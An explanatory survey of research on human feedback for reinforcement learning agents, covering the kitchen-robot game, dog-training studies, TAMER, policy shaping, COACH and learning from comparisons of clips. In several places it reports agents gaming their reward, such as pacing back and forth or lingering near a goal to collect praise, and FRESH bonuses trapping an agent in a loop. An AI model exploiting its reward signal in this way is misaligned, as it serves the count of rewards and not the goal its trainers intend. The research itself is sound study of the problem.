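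Players may have used some rewards to tell the robot what to do next, rather than to praise what it had done. The instructions described the messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. No sensible way of baking the cake would justify a reward at that point, so the researchers took it to mean "pick this up next". For eight players, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the object the robot had last used. Q-learning credits such a reward to the robot's last action, so if the robot has just put down the spoon, it learns that putting down the spoon is good.

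These habits conflict with the assumption that feedback is a reward, because the number may not concern what has just happened and zero may not be neutral. A robot that adds up praise may collect more reward by never finishing, like the agent that waited next to its goal to collect mistaken rewards. If the robot receives +1 for 70% of its steps and −1 for the rest, it averages 0.4 per step. With its discount factor of 0.75, that adds up to 1.6, more than the maximum of 1 that a player could give for the finished cake.

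With the standard algorithm, 17 of the 18 players succeeded in teaching the task, though penalties built into the game helped. According to *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2005), an earlier account of what appears to be the same experiment, the game deducted 0.04 in every state short of the goal and 1 for a disaster such as putting the eggs in the oven. Thomaz and Breazeal also proposed a separate channel for guidance, in which the player marks an object before the robot acts and the robot then chooses among the actions that involve that object. In a second user study, reported in 2006, they found that adding guidance significantly improved learning on several measures.

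Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared judgement and guidance. Their agent drove a car that was too weak to drive straight up a hill, so it had to rock back and forth to gain speed. The researchers explained the best strategy to 20 students. Ten then judged the car's last action as right or wrong, and the other ten told it whether to accelerate left or right next. The judges' feedback was positive 66.22% of the time on average, and even the most critical student approved 57.14% of the time.

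The students who gave instructions were almost twice as accurate as those who judged the agent's actions. Bignold and colleagues suspect that slow reactions explain much of the gap. "Go right" is usually still good advice one step late, but a late "wrong" applies to a different action. Even with only ten people in each group, the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The finding that instructors took part in a larger share of the steps is weaker. Its p-value of 0.11 counts as significant only because the researchers raised the threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.1146, exactly the p-value of another of their comparisons.

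### Rewards as messages

A player who rewards an empty bowl is using the reward to tell the robot something rather than to reinforce what it did. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people generally use reward and punishment this way. Their test relies on the pacing problem, in which a trainer praises each step towards the goal and the agent walks back and forth to collect more praise. A trainer who thinks of feedback as reinforcement has to make sure that walking in a circle never earns a net reward, but one who thinks of it as a message about which steps are correct doesn't.

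In the first experiment, 39 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, trained virtual dogs to reach a house. The yard had nine tiles, with a path around two sides of a garden that the dogs had to avoid. Each person watched 24 different dogs take one step each and responded to each step on a slider that ranged from a mild electric shock to treats, with scolding, no response and praise in between. The researchers then combined the responses into walks and checked whether any walk that ended where it began would give a dog more reward than punishment.

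That depends on how many praises make up for a scolding, so the researchers asked each participant whether a dog would prefer, for example, two scoldings and two praises to nothing at all. Of the 39 participants, 25 thought it would. The researchers used these answers, instead of their own arithmetic, to judge circles through the garden. By this standard, 36 of the 39 had made at least one circle worthwhile. A six-step circle up the path and back through the garden earned an average of 1.20, on a scale where a few treats count as 1.

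People might mean a biscuit as payment and "good dog" as a message, so Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new participants. Half could respond only physically (with a shock, tap, rub or biscuit) and half only with words. In the physical group, 36 of 40 participants rewarded a circle, as did 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

Evidence that teachers stop giving intermediate rewards once a dog has learned the route would weaken the theory more. In the next experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight "days". Its behaviour was scripted to improve regardless of their feedback, although every participant believed it was at least slightly responsive to them. After two perfect days it walked the six-step circle, and participants still gave it a total of 0.67 on average. With seven perfect days and 41 new participants, the total fell to 0.19, statistically indistinguishable from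 zero. Rewards for correct steps along the path had shrunk but were still clearly positive. The evidence against the view that people give rewards to be added up is therefore strongest for the early stages of teaching. In a third set of experiments, people trained agents that really learned, some by adding up rewards and others by treating them as messages. Ho and colleagues report the same strong bias towards communication.

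However, people didn't all mean the same thing by their feedback. Of the 39 people in the first experiment, 15 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, as if to tell the dog it was allowed there. Most of these 16 had correctly described the goal as reaching the house, so they hadn't misunderstood the task. If a dog turns back along the path, the first group punishes it and the second rewards it. A learner designed to treat feedback as communication still has to infer which group its teacher belongs to.

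This experiment also shows that people don't always prefer praise. Participants had to respond to every step, including the wrong ones, and used reward and punishment about equally. The bias toward praise in the other studies may therefore come partly from what people chose to comment on.

### One step, three verdicts

The teachers of the improving dog estimated its ability each day, and their estimates had an average correlation of 0.95 with the ability the researchers had programmed. Teachers who know how good a learner is may take that into account when they judge it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, devised an experiment to isolate this effect.

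Participants, again from Mechanical Turk, trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each participant watched one of these behaviours twice. On the third walk, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback, given on a scale from −50 to 50, for the first step of that walk.

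| Behaviour on the first two walks | The detour was | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | an improvement | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | no change | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | a deterioration | −10.8 | −18 |

A fixed reward function assigns one number to each action in each situation. Here the dog took the same step from the same tile, but the sign of the feedback depended on what the dog had done before. If a learner averages all its past feedback, early praise for the detour (9.8) and later punishment for it (−10.8) come to −0.5, which is nearly neutral.

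MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people judge an action by its advantage, which is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of continuing as the agent usually does. This idea is the basis of their training method, COACH. Suppose the shortest route is worth 10, the detour 6 and the walk across the green 2. The advantage of the detour is then 4 for a bad dog, 0 for an alright dog and −4 for a good dog.

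The results only partly fit the formula. It predicts neutral feedback for the alright dog, but that dog got the harshest punishment of the three. The difference between the alright and good dogs was too small to be reliable, but both averages were clearly below zero. Perhaps participants lost patience with a dog that repeated a mistake they had already punished twice. The researchers had also told participants in advance that their dog was bad, alright or good, so the label may have contributed to the effect. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's behaviour, but much weaker evidence for the formula.

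The dependence can be useful. A teacher can praise the detour while the dog is still trampling the green, then punish it once the dog is ready to learn the shortest route. She can also save effort by no longer praising what the dog already does reliably. A learner that assumes fixed rewards will wrongly treat the later punishment as a correction of the earlier praise, and the missing praise as a sign that the behavior has become less valuable.

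### What a silent trainer means

Researchers had noticed before 2017 that trainers often give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the trainers may have been satisfied with the agent or tired. In the kitchen game, players gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the rate instead rose over the first three quarters of the session. Many said they gave more once they realised that their feedback was helping.

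Silence therefore has no fixed meaning, but a learner that knows the trainer's habits can still get information from it. A trainer who praises 80% of right actions and scolds 20% of wrong ones is silent after 20% of right actions and 80% of wrong ones. If half of the agent's actions are right, an action met with silence has an 80% chance of being wrong. If the trainer instead praises 20% of right actions and scolds 80% of wrong ones, that action has an 80% chance of being right.

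The agent's skill matters too. Once 95% of its actions are right, even the first trainer's silences mostly follow right actions:

0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 0.83

Silence is still evidence against the action, but the starting assumption is much more favorable to the action. A learner that records every silence as a reward of zero loses this information.

Loftin and colleagues built the idea into an algorithm called SABL. As MacGlashan and colleagues describe it, SABL treats each response as evidence about the behaviour the trainer wants, and it can learn how often a particular trainer gives explicit praise or punishment. SABL therefore allows for differences between trainers, but it still assumes that feedback doesn't depend on the agent's current policy. If a trainer praised the detour in the first hour and ignored it in the second, SABL would model the trainer as inconsistent.

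### The noisily rational teacher

Most algorithms use a simpler account of the teacher. It is the model behind the formula for comparisons, extended to any number of options. If the options have rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, the probability that a person chooses option i is

exp(βRᵢ) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂) + …)

Physicists call this a Boltzmann distribution. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the teacher chooses the best option 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. With β = 2, she chooses the best 87% of the time. She is rational because she is always more likely to choose a better option, and noisy because she sometimes picks a worse one by chance. Her mistakes follow no other pattern, so they average out as data accumulate.

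The model is also attractive because it covers many kinds of feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work by Jeon and colleagues that treats demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and direct rewards all as choices from a set of options. A learner can then combine them in a single calculation, provided it knows what the options were, which is a demanding condition. For example, a kitchen player who clicks on the bowl is choosing among things the robot might do next, but the algorithm treats her click as a choice of grade for what the robot has just done.

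Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that the model is too simple in three respects. Feedback depends on the person, since a conscientious user may judge differently from a careless one, and a novice may be able to evaluate a task that only an expert could demonstrate. It also depends on context, so a doctor may be more careful with a medical system than a phone owner is with a phone assistant. And it changes over time as people learn about the system or lose energy and motivation. This is a position paper without an experiment, but the dog studies support much of it. The two groups of dog trainers in the path experiment gave different feedback on identical steps, and neither group was making random mistakes. Trainers also judged the detour differently depending on the dog's history, which a constant reward cannot reproduce at any value of β.

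Using simple models of human feedback is still reasonable. Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge that researchers use them mainly because they keep learning tractable. A learner also doesn't need an accurate model of its teacher as long as the errors don't change the ranking. If 60% of people prefer the better of two translations, for whatever reasons, the model's estimate of how much better it is may be wrong, but the model will still rank it first.

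Comparisons may remove some of the biases found in these studies. A trainer who judges two actions in the same state against the agent's usual behaviour would give them scores of Q(s, a) − V(s) and Q(s, b) − V(s). Subtracting one score from the other cancels V(s), which is the moving standard, along with any uniform bias towards praise. But comparisons don't help if most people prefer the worse option, as they might with fluent mistranslations.

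Tests of this defence have had mixed results. The Q-learning agent took the kitchen players' messages at face value and nearly always learned the task, but it learned better when players could give guidance through a separate channel. Lindner and El-Assady cite evidence that existing methods perform much worse when their assumptions about people are wrong, but they note that B-Pref, the benchmark built to study this, uses simulated irrationality that isn't based on human data. They also report mixed results from an attempt to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them.

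Metz and colleagues describe what a fuller model would need to include. They surveyed 141 papers published between 2008 and 2024 and identified nine dimensions for classifying feedback and seven measures of its quality, grouped by whether they concern the person, the interface or the learning system. In their formal description, every piece of feedback depends on the state of all three. The person may be knowledgeable or exhausted, the interface may offer a slider or only two buttons, and the agent may be early in training or nearly finished. This accounts for the dog whose detour earned praise only after worse behaviour, and for the players who could give guidance only through a reward button. The description doesn't specify how much each factor matters in a given task.

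### Known goals and toy tasks

Applying numbers from these studies, such as 69.8% praise, to another system would be risky. The 18 players of the kitchen game rated their experience with machine learning above average, and four of them had to interrupt their sessions because of a software error. The students who trained the car did so for a single episode. The path experiments described here had nearly 200 participants in total, but each participant taught a route across nine tiles.

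In most of the experiments the learner was also a dog, and people have firm ideas about how to train dogs. Ho and colleagues ran one version with preschool children as the learners. A rater who scores sentences from a translation system, however, may not think of herself as training anyone. The experiments also don't cover long sessions. Bignold and colleagues mention earlier research in which people who had to answer a stream of questions from a learning system reported that they would "turn their brain off".

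The experimenters also chose the goal and explained it before training began, so the participants knew exactly what they were trying to teach. This let the experimenters distinguish an unusual way of giving feedback from a misunderstanding of the task, and calculate how accurate the students' advice was. But a user who wants translations to sound right to her may discover what she wants only as she reads them, so her feedback could change with her goal even if the system stays the same.

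## Experiments with live trainers who reward and punish an agent

A known goal makes it easy to test a learning algorithm, though it limits what studies of teachers can show. The researcher chooses a task with a score, such as a video game, hides the score from the agent, and asks a person to watch and press "good" or "bad". The researcher then uses the score to measure how much the agent learned. This only works when somebody can specify the score in advance, and a translation service has no such score.

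The designer of the algorithm has to decide what a press means. If the agent simply added up the signals as rewards, it might walk back and forth to collect praise. The three best-known methods each avoid this with a different reading:

| Method | What "good" means | What a press changes |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | The trainer gives this action a high mark | The mark the agent predicts for the action |
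| Policy shaping | This is the right action here | The count of votes for the action |
| COACH | This was better than what the agent usually does | The probability of choosing the action |

### Predicting the trainer's signal

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". The trainer does the planning, so the agent only has to learn a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts her signal for action a in state s, which is an ordinary supervised learning problem. At every step, the program

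1. adds up the signals since the last step to get a number h,
2. subtracts the signal it predicted from h, if h isn't zero, and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference,
3. observes the new state and predicts the signal for every available action,
4. takes the action with the highest prediction.

For example, if the prediction for "left" is 0.2 and the trainer sends 1, the error is 0.8. A program that corrects a quarter of the error raises the prediction to 0.4. In their experiments, Knox and Stone computed the prediction as a weighted sum of features of the state and action, so a button press also changed the predictions for similar situations.

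When h is zero, the program changes nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or been satisfied with the result and stopped giving feedback. The predictions need only rank the actions in the same order as her marks do. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so they recommended models that can keep adjusting to new signals.

The agent doesn't need random actions to explore, since the trainer's disapproval lowers the reward it predicts for a bad action until another action looks better. But if she praises an adequate action, the agent repeats it and may never try a better one. Knox and Stone concede that the agent needs another way to explore when there are actions the trainer doesn't know about or can't evaluate. A Go program that plays against itself isn't limited by what a trainer knows or can evaluate.

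Lay users trained TAMER agents in two domains, and the agents needed fewer attempts to learn a good policy than algorithms that learned on their own. In one domain, Tetris, Knox and Stone told trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. Both tasks already had a performance measure, so the result doesn't show how well people could define a goal that has none.

### Spreading a late signal over several actions

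If several seconds pass between steps, a trainer can respond to one action before the next begins. If the agent acts several times a second, she can't, and her signal arrives when the agent is already doing something else. TAMER then divides the signal among recent actions according to the probability that she meant each of them. If a step lasted from time t₁ to time t₂ and the signal came at time t, the weight of that step is

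w = the probability that her reaction took between t − t₂ and t − t₁

MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. If every delay in this range is equally likely and the agent takes a step every 0.25 seconds, a signal at the end of a step has the following weights:

| Time from step to signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 seconds | 0.08 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 seconds | 0.42 |
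| 0.5 to 0.75 seconds | 0.42 |
| 0.75 to 1 second | 0.08 |

TAMER multiplies the prediction for each step by its weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with the trainer's signal. Errors in the separate predictions can cancel out in this total. Suppose two actions have a weight of 0.5 each, the agent predicts 2 for one and 0 for the other, and the trainer sends 1. The weighted total is also 1, so the measured error is zero and the agent learns nothing, even if both predictions are wrong.

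*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) changed this by comparing the signal with each prediction separately and using the weight only to decide how much each comparison counts. In the example, both predictions move towards 1. The agent still can't tell from one press which action the trainer liked. It can learn this only after the two actions have occurred alongside different actions and received different signals.

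### Bowling from pixels

Warnell and colleagues also replaced TAMER's weighted sum with a neural network, so that the agent could learn from screen images. They chose the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a ball, releases it and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. The agent saw the two latest frames, a total of 51,200 numbers. A trainer can't send enough signals in a few minutes to train a large network to recognize what is on the screen.

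The researchers therefore trained an autoencoder before the trainer arrived, using images from an agent that played at random. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each image, in this case to 100 numbers, and then tries to reconstruct the image from them. The human signals only had to train a small network that took these 100 numbers as input and predicted a mark for each of the four possible actions. The program also stored every signal and learned from it repeatedly, so it could update this network every 10 steps even though trainers sent a signal only about once every 25 steps.

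Nine people each played two games, practised training for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes, sending roughly 1,000 signals. After 7 minutes, the agents' average score was higher than the trainers', and by the end it was higher than a professional game tester's. Six of the nine trained an agent that bowled better than they did. Another nine people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same images, but those agents didn't learn to play usefully.

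Algorithms that learned from the game's own score did worse than the agents with human trainers. Several had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training. In this case, a thousand human signals were more useful than an exact reward that the agent could collect millions of times, probably because the game's reward came late. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) explains that when a player knocks down all the pins with one throw, the game adds the points only at the end of the next turn. The algorithm then has trouble working out which throw earned them, whereas a trainer can praise the throw within seconds.

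The trainers also tended to wait until the pins fell before judging a throw, which TAMER's designers hadn't expected. As a result, the feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the actions that mattered. Warnell and colleagues had assumed that every delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds was equally likely, which puts 53% of the weight on those actions. The gamma distribution that Knox and Stone suggested, with a mean of 0.56 seconds, puts less than 1% there. When eight people trained agents with the gamma distribution, the agents learned less well.

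The trainers could see the result of each action in the bowling game, so they didn't have to predict it, and the game recorded the same result as points. Warnell and colleagues attribute part of their success to bowling being hard to do and easy to judge. This limits what the experiment can tell us about feedback from people who can't see such a result, such as someone reading a translation from a language she doesn't know.

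### Judging a recording

Xiao and colleagues removed the reaction-time problem by showing the trainer recordings, which she could watch at reduced speed. She marked actions and game situations as good or bad, and could say she wasn't sure or skip the rest. Ten small networks with shared lower layers learned to predict her marks, each from a different sample, and the program discarded predictions on which the networks disagreed too much. The agent received a bonus on top of the game's score when the networks predicted approval.

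Before training, the researchers collected 500 marks for Bowling and 5,000 for a skiing game, and they collected more during training. The agent averaged 187 points in Bowling, compared with the roughly 180 that Xiao and colleagues give for Deep TAMER. In the skiing game it matched a human expert. In Bowling, marks on actions alone worked almost as well as marks on both actions and situations, but marks on situations alone weren't enough.

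Trainers gave about five bad marks for every good one, the opposite of what the kitchen game would suggest. Some recordings showed random play, so there may have been little to praise. Trainers may also feel less need to encourage the learner when they review recordings than when they watch it live.

In FRESH, the agent still learned from the game's score, so people were helping it reach a goal it already had. Even so, the bonuses could trap the agent in a loop early in training, and the researchers had to add a penalty for staying in nearly the same place.

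### Counting votes

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat each signal as a vote on whether an action is right. They assume that the teacher knows the right action, but that the agent receives the correct vote only with probability C. A "right" therefore multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1 − C), and a "wrong" divides them by the same amount. If the odds are even to begin with and there are d more votes for the action than against it, the probability that it is right is

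C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

With C = 0.7 and d = 3, this is 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027), or about 0.93. Five votes for and two against give the same value as three for and none against, because opposite votes cancel.

With a teacher who is right only 55% of the time, a surplus of three gives a probability of 0.65, and reaching 0.93 takes a surplus of 13. The surplus for a right action grows by an average of 2C − 1 per vote, so this teacher needs around 130 votes to build a surplus of 13, while the better teacher needs seven or eight to build a surplus of three.

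The calculation changes if exactly one action in each situation is right, because a vote for one action then counts against all the others. The probability of an action is in that case proportional to

C^(its own surplus) × (1 − C)^(the sum of the other surpluses)

Suppose one of four actions has a surplus of three, the others have no votes, and C is still 0.7. The first action gets 0.343 and the others get 0.027 each, so the first action's probability is 0.343/0.424, or about 0.81. This is lower than before because there are now three other actions that the teacher has not judged.

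The algorithm, called Advise, also learns from the environment's own reward. It estimates from experience how likely each action is to be the best, multiplies these probabilities by those from the votes, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. For example, if there are two actions and experience gives one of them a probability of 0.2 while the votes give it 0.93, the combined probability is

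(0.2 × 0.93) / (0.2 × 0.93 + 0.8 × 0.07) ≈ 0.77

If both sources are unsure, neither dominates. Once the agent has learned enough from its own experience, a few mistaken votes make little difference.

Griffith's group tested Advise with a program in place of human trainers. They labelled the best action by hand in every state of two miniature games, a Pac-Man on a 5 × 5 grid and a Frogger on a 4 × 4 grid, and the program used these labels to vote on the agent's actions. They could adjust how often it voted and how accurately. They measured how much more reward the agent earned over 300 games than an agent without a teacher, as a share of the maximum possible reward. With perfect votes after every action, Advise gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. Converting the same votes into rewards gained 0.54 and 0.11.

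When votes were 80% accurate and were given for half of the actions, Advise gained 0.22 in Frogger, compared with 0.05 for converting votes into rewards. In Pac-Man, Advise gained only 0.13, compared with 0.17 for the conversion. Another method, which used votes only to influence the choice of action, gained 0.25 in Pac-Man, even though Advise had been given the true value of C and the other methods kept settings chosen for perfect votes.

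Nobody knows C in advance for a real teacher. If a program assumes C is 0.9 when it is actually 0.6, it treats a surplus of three as near certainty, although the true probability is 0.77. The formula also assumes that errors are equally likely for every action. Griffith and colleagues left the problem of late signals for future work.

### Replacing the critic with a person

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", for trainers who judge an action against the agent's usual behaviour. It modifies a standard type of algorithm with two parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected, which is an estimate of the action's advantage. In COACH, the trainer's signal takes the place of the critic's estimate. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, each signal f changes them by

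Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where α is the step size, π(s, a) is the probability of the chosen action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest. The division compensates for the fact that the agent tries likely actions more often and therefore gets more signals about them.

For example, an agent with two actions, a preference number for each, and a step size of 0.5 might choose "forward" 20% of the time. One signal of +1 for going forward raises that probability to about 36%, and one of −1 lowers it to about 10%. If the agent already goes forward 95% of the time, another +1 raises the probability only to 95.2%. The trainer can therefore stop praising a habit once it is established, because more praise would add little and a signal of zero changes nothing.

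COACH also tolerates bias that is the same for every action in a given state. If a trainer is fond of praise and adds the same amount to her signal whichever action the agent takes, the additions cancel out on average, although they make learning noisier. The bias doesn't cancel if she sends encouragement after some actions and stays silent after others.

MacGlashan and colleagues prove that the basic rule leads to a policy that no small change can improve, if the trainer's signals match the advantage on average. To give such signals, the trainer would need to know how likely the agent is to take each action, which she can only guess by watching it.

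COACH was tested on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds from camera images. The trainer used a game controller to send +1, −1 or +4. The program applied each signal to the movement from about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing strength, to the movements before that. For +1 and −1, the strength fell by 5% per movement, so a movement one second further back got about a fifth of the full effect. For +4, it fell by only 0.01% per movement, so a movement a minute earlier still got 83%. The trainer could therefore correct a single turn or reward a whole manoeuvre.

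The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. For one of them, the trainer used a method that animal trainers call luring. The trainer taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave feedback of +4 for the whole approach. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of the two that combined several skills.

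MacGlashan and colleagues attributed the failures to the way TAMER treats every signal as a score to predict. They demonstrated the problem in a separate test, described here with illustrative numbers. Suppose the trainer praises the robot with many quick presses for staying still when it sees the ball, and the program adds them up to a score of 10. She then teaches it to drive forward when it sees the cylinder, with a score of 5. When both objects are present, the robot correctly stays still, and she rewards it with a single press. That press is a score of only 1, so it lowers the prediction for staying still. If the prediction falls below 5, the robot drives forward, having unlearned the correct behaviour because of praise. In COACH, any praise makes an action more likely.

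This is a convincing demonstration that the two readings can lead to opposite behaviour, but weak evidence that COACH suits ordinary users. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how each method worked and used the training strategies that COACH supports. The study did not measure how the methods compared across several trainers, and it relied on image features designed by hand around the ball and the cylinder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) introduced Deep COACH, which learns from raw images in the game Minecraft instead of hand-designed features.

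COACH can settle on poor behaviour, despite the word "convergent" in its name. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen with rewards, labels for correct actions, and even advantages, the signal COACH was meant for. The paper also proposes a variant that treats each run of the task as a unit, and proves that it converges for all three kinds of signal.

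### Trainers who press the wrong button

COACH cannot recognise a mistaken signal. Li and colleagues developed CANDERE-COACH in 2024 to address this. Sumyk and Kosovan report that the method filters an unreliable teacher's signals of approval and disapproval during training, before they can change the policy, and that it coped with substantial noise.

Any such filter has to compare each signal with something, and without a known score it can only use the other signals. If a trainer is wrong 30% of the time and her errors are independent, the majority of nine signals about the same action is right about 90% of the time. A program can then discard the signals that disagree with the majority. It can't catch a mistake that she repeats every time, because the majority is then wrong too.

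A filter that compares new signals with old ones also conflicts with the idea behind COACH. When a trainer raises her standards, as the dog trainers did with the detour, the filter could treat the change as an error. To avoid this, it would have to discard old signals about as fast as her standards change, which leaves fewer signals to compare.

Sumyk and Kosovan instead correct for known error rates, without discarding anything. Their agents operate desktop software, and a vision-language model judges from the final screenshot whether the agent has completed the task. With this correction and a separate agent for each operating system, the success rate rose from 8.4% to 20.3% on a set of macOS tasks and from 28.3% to 43.2% on a set of Linux tasks.

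The researchers reserved a third of their 7,560 tasks for measuring the judge's errors. A model can judge thousands of tasks without getting tired or changing its standards. Measuring a live trainer's errors in the same way would take much of the time she has for training, and the result might no longer hold an hour later.

### Reading faces and brain signals

A trainer who has to press a button can't give her full attention to anything else, so some researchers have tried to read her spontaneous reactions instead. Xiao and colleagues mention DQN-TAMER, an extension of TAMER that infers the trainer's reward from her facial expressions. But she may frown at a phone message or smile at an entertaining failure, so the program has to work out both whether she is pleased and whether the agent is the reason.

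Brain signals might be more specific. When people notice an error, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, the error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), used this response to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting the objects in between. A neural network estimated the probability p that a two-second recording contained an error response, and the agent received a reward of 1 − p. Kim combined this reward with rewards for completing the task and penalties for collisions.

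The network classified most people's recordings with 70% to 90% accuracy. The multiplier for random errors implies that a learner would need about four times as many labels from a person at 70% as from one at 90%. Extra labels are easier to collect from brain signals than from button presses, because the person produces the signals without extra effort.

Kim compared the method with an agent that received only the task rewards and collision penalties, and with one that also received a hand-written reward for staying close to an ideal path. In the last third of training, the results were as follows:

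| Rewards | Success rate | Path efficiency | Deviation from ideal path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards and penalties only | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| With decoded brain signals | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| With hand-written path reward | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

Kim calls the performance with brain signals comparable to that with the hand-written reward. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.39 around the success rate of 0.39, so this description may be fair even though the averages make it look generous. The brain signals clearly helped compared with task rewards alone. They helped more when Kim gave them a larger weight, which suggests that the main comparison may understate how much they can help.

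However, nobody watched this arm learn. During training, Kim replayed recordings from twelve people who had worn the electrodes in an earlier experiment with a different robot. The program must have matched "error" and "no error" recordings to what the arm was doing, because otherwise the signals would have carried no information about the arm's movements. That matching required a standard of good movement. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can learn through a noisy decoder. It can't show whether a person watching the arm for 150,000 steps would keep producing usable signals.

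The original recordings came from people who saw a robot violate their expectations, but a surprising movement isn't always a bad one. If an arm finds an unusual but better route around the cereal box, an observer may at first react to it as an error. A trainer with a button can wait until the can is safely in place before judging the route, as the bowling trainers waited to see what happened to the pins.

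## Experiments with comparisons, simulated teachers and real people

A trainer who responds to the agent's actions as they happen has to stay for as long as the agent learns. That is practical for fifteen minutes of bowling, but many reinforcement learners need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem with a reward model, a neural network that learns from a limited number of human judgements and then provides the agent's rewards in the person's place. Most later work on learning from comparisons in games and robotics follows this design.

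### Two clips and a choice

Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts and learns with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using the reward model's output as its reward.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour. A person picks the clip in which better things happen, calls it a tie, or clicks "can't tell".
3. The program trains the reward model on the choices it has collected.

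As the reward model improves, the agent behaves differently, which gives the person new clips to compare.

The reward model assigns a reward to every step, and the program adds up the rewards in each clip. Training adjusts these rewards to make the choices people made more probable under the Bradley–Terry model. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, and the program discards "can't tell" answers.

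Christiano's group also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. Suppose the totals differ by 10 and the person hits the wrong key. Without this assumption, the model assigns her answer a probability of about 0.00005, and the training penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 10. With it, the probability is 0.05 and the penalty is 3, so one mistake does less damage to a correct model.

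The program trains three reward models on different samples of the answers and selects the pairs of clips on which their predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random.

Having people keep answering while the agent learned mattered more. When the program collected all its labels at the start, the agent later reached situations that the reward model had never learned to judge. In Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so rallies continued indefinitely.

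The agent had to learn the goal from the comparisons alone, so the researchers removed other clues. They blacked out the score on the screen. They also let a run continue after a robot fell over, because the agent could have learned that falling was bad if the run had ended there.

### People against a program that never errs

For comparison, the researchers replaced the person with a program that looked up the true reward of both clips and always picked the clip with the higher reward. Such a program is called a simulated teacher, and its answers are called synthetic labels.

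On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning after 700 labels. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. If human errors were random, the multiplier for noisy labels would imply that labels are half as efficient when about 15% of them are wrong, though that formula describes a simple survey, not the training of a neural network.

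On seven Atari games, people made 5,500 choices between clips per game. The clips covered at most 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, about half a percent. Agents trained on human labels did about as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels.

A teacher that reports the true reward without error isn't always the best one. People did better than the program on Ant, a four-legged robot. Their instructions told them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn to walk. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely receives the reward for doing so. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent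 outperformed one that learned from the game's score with the same type of algorithm.

In Qbert, however, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of this game are confusing. This did not affect the simulated teacher, a program that labeled clips directly from the reward without interpreting the screen.

These comparisons are rough. Each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic results are averages of five runs in robotics and three in Atari. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs. One of the researchers labelled the Reacher and Cheetah robotics tasks because time was short. Progress on the hopping robot was irregular because one contractor did not keep to the labelling schedule.

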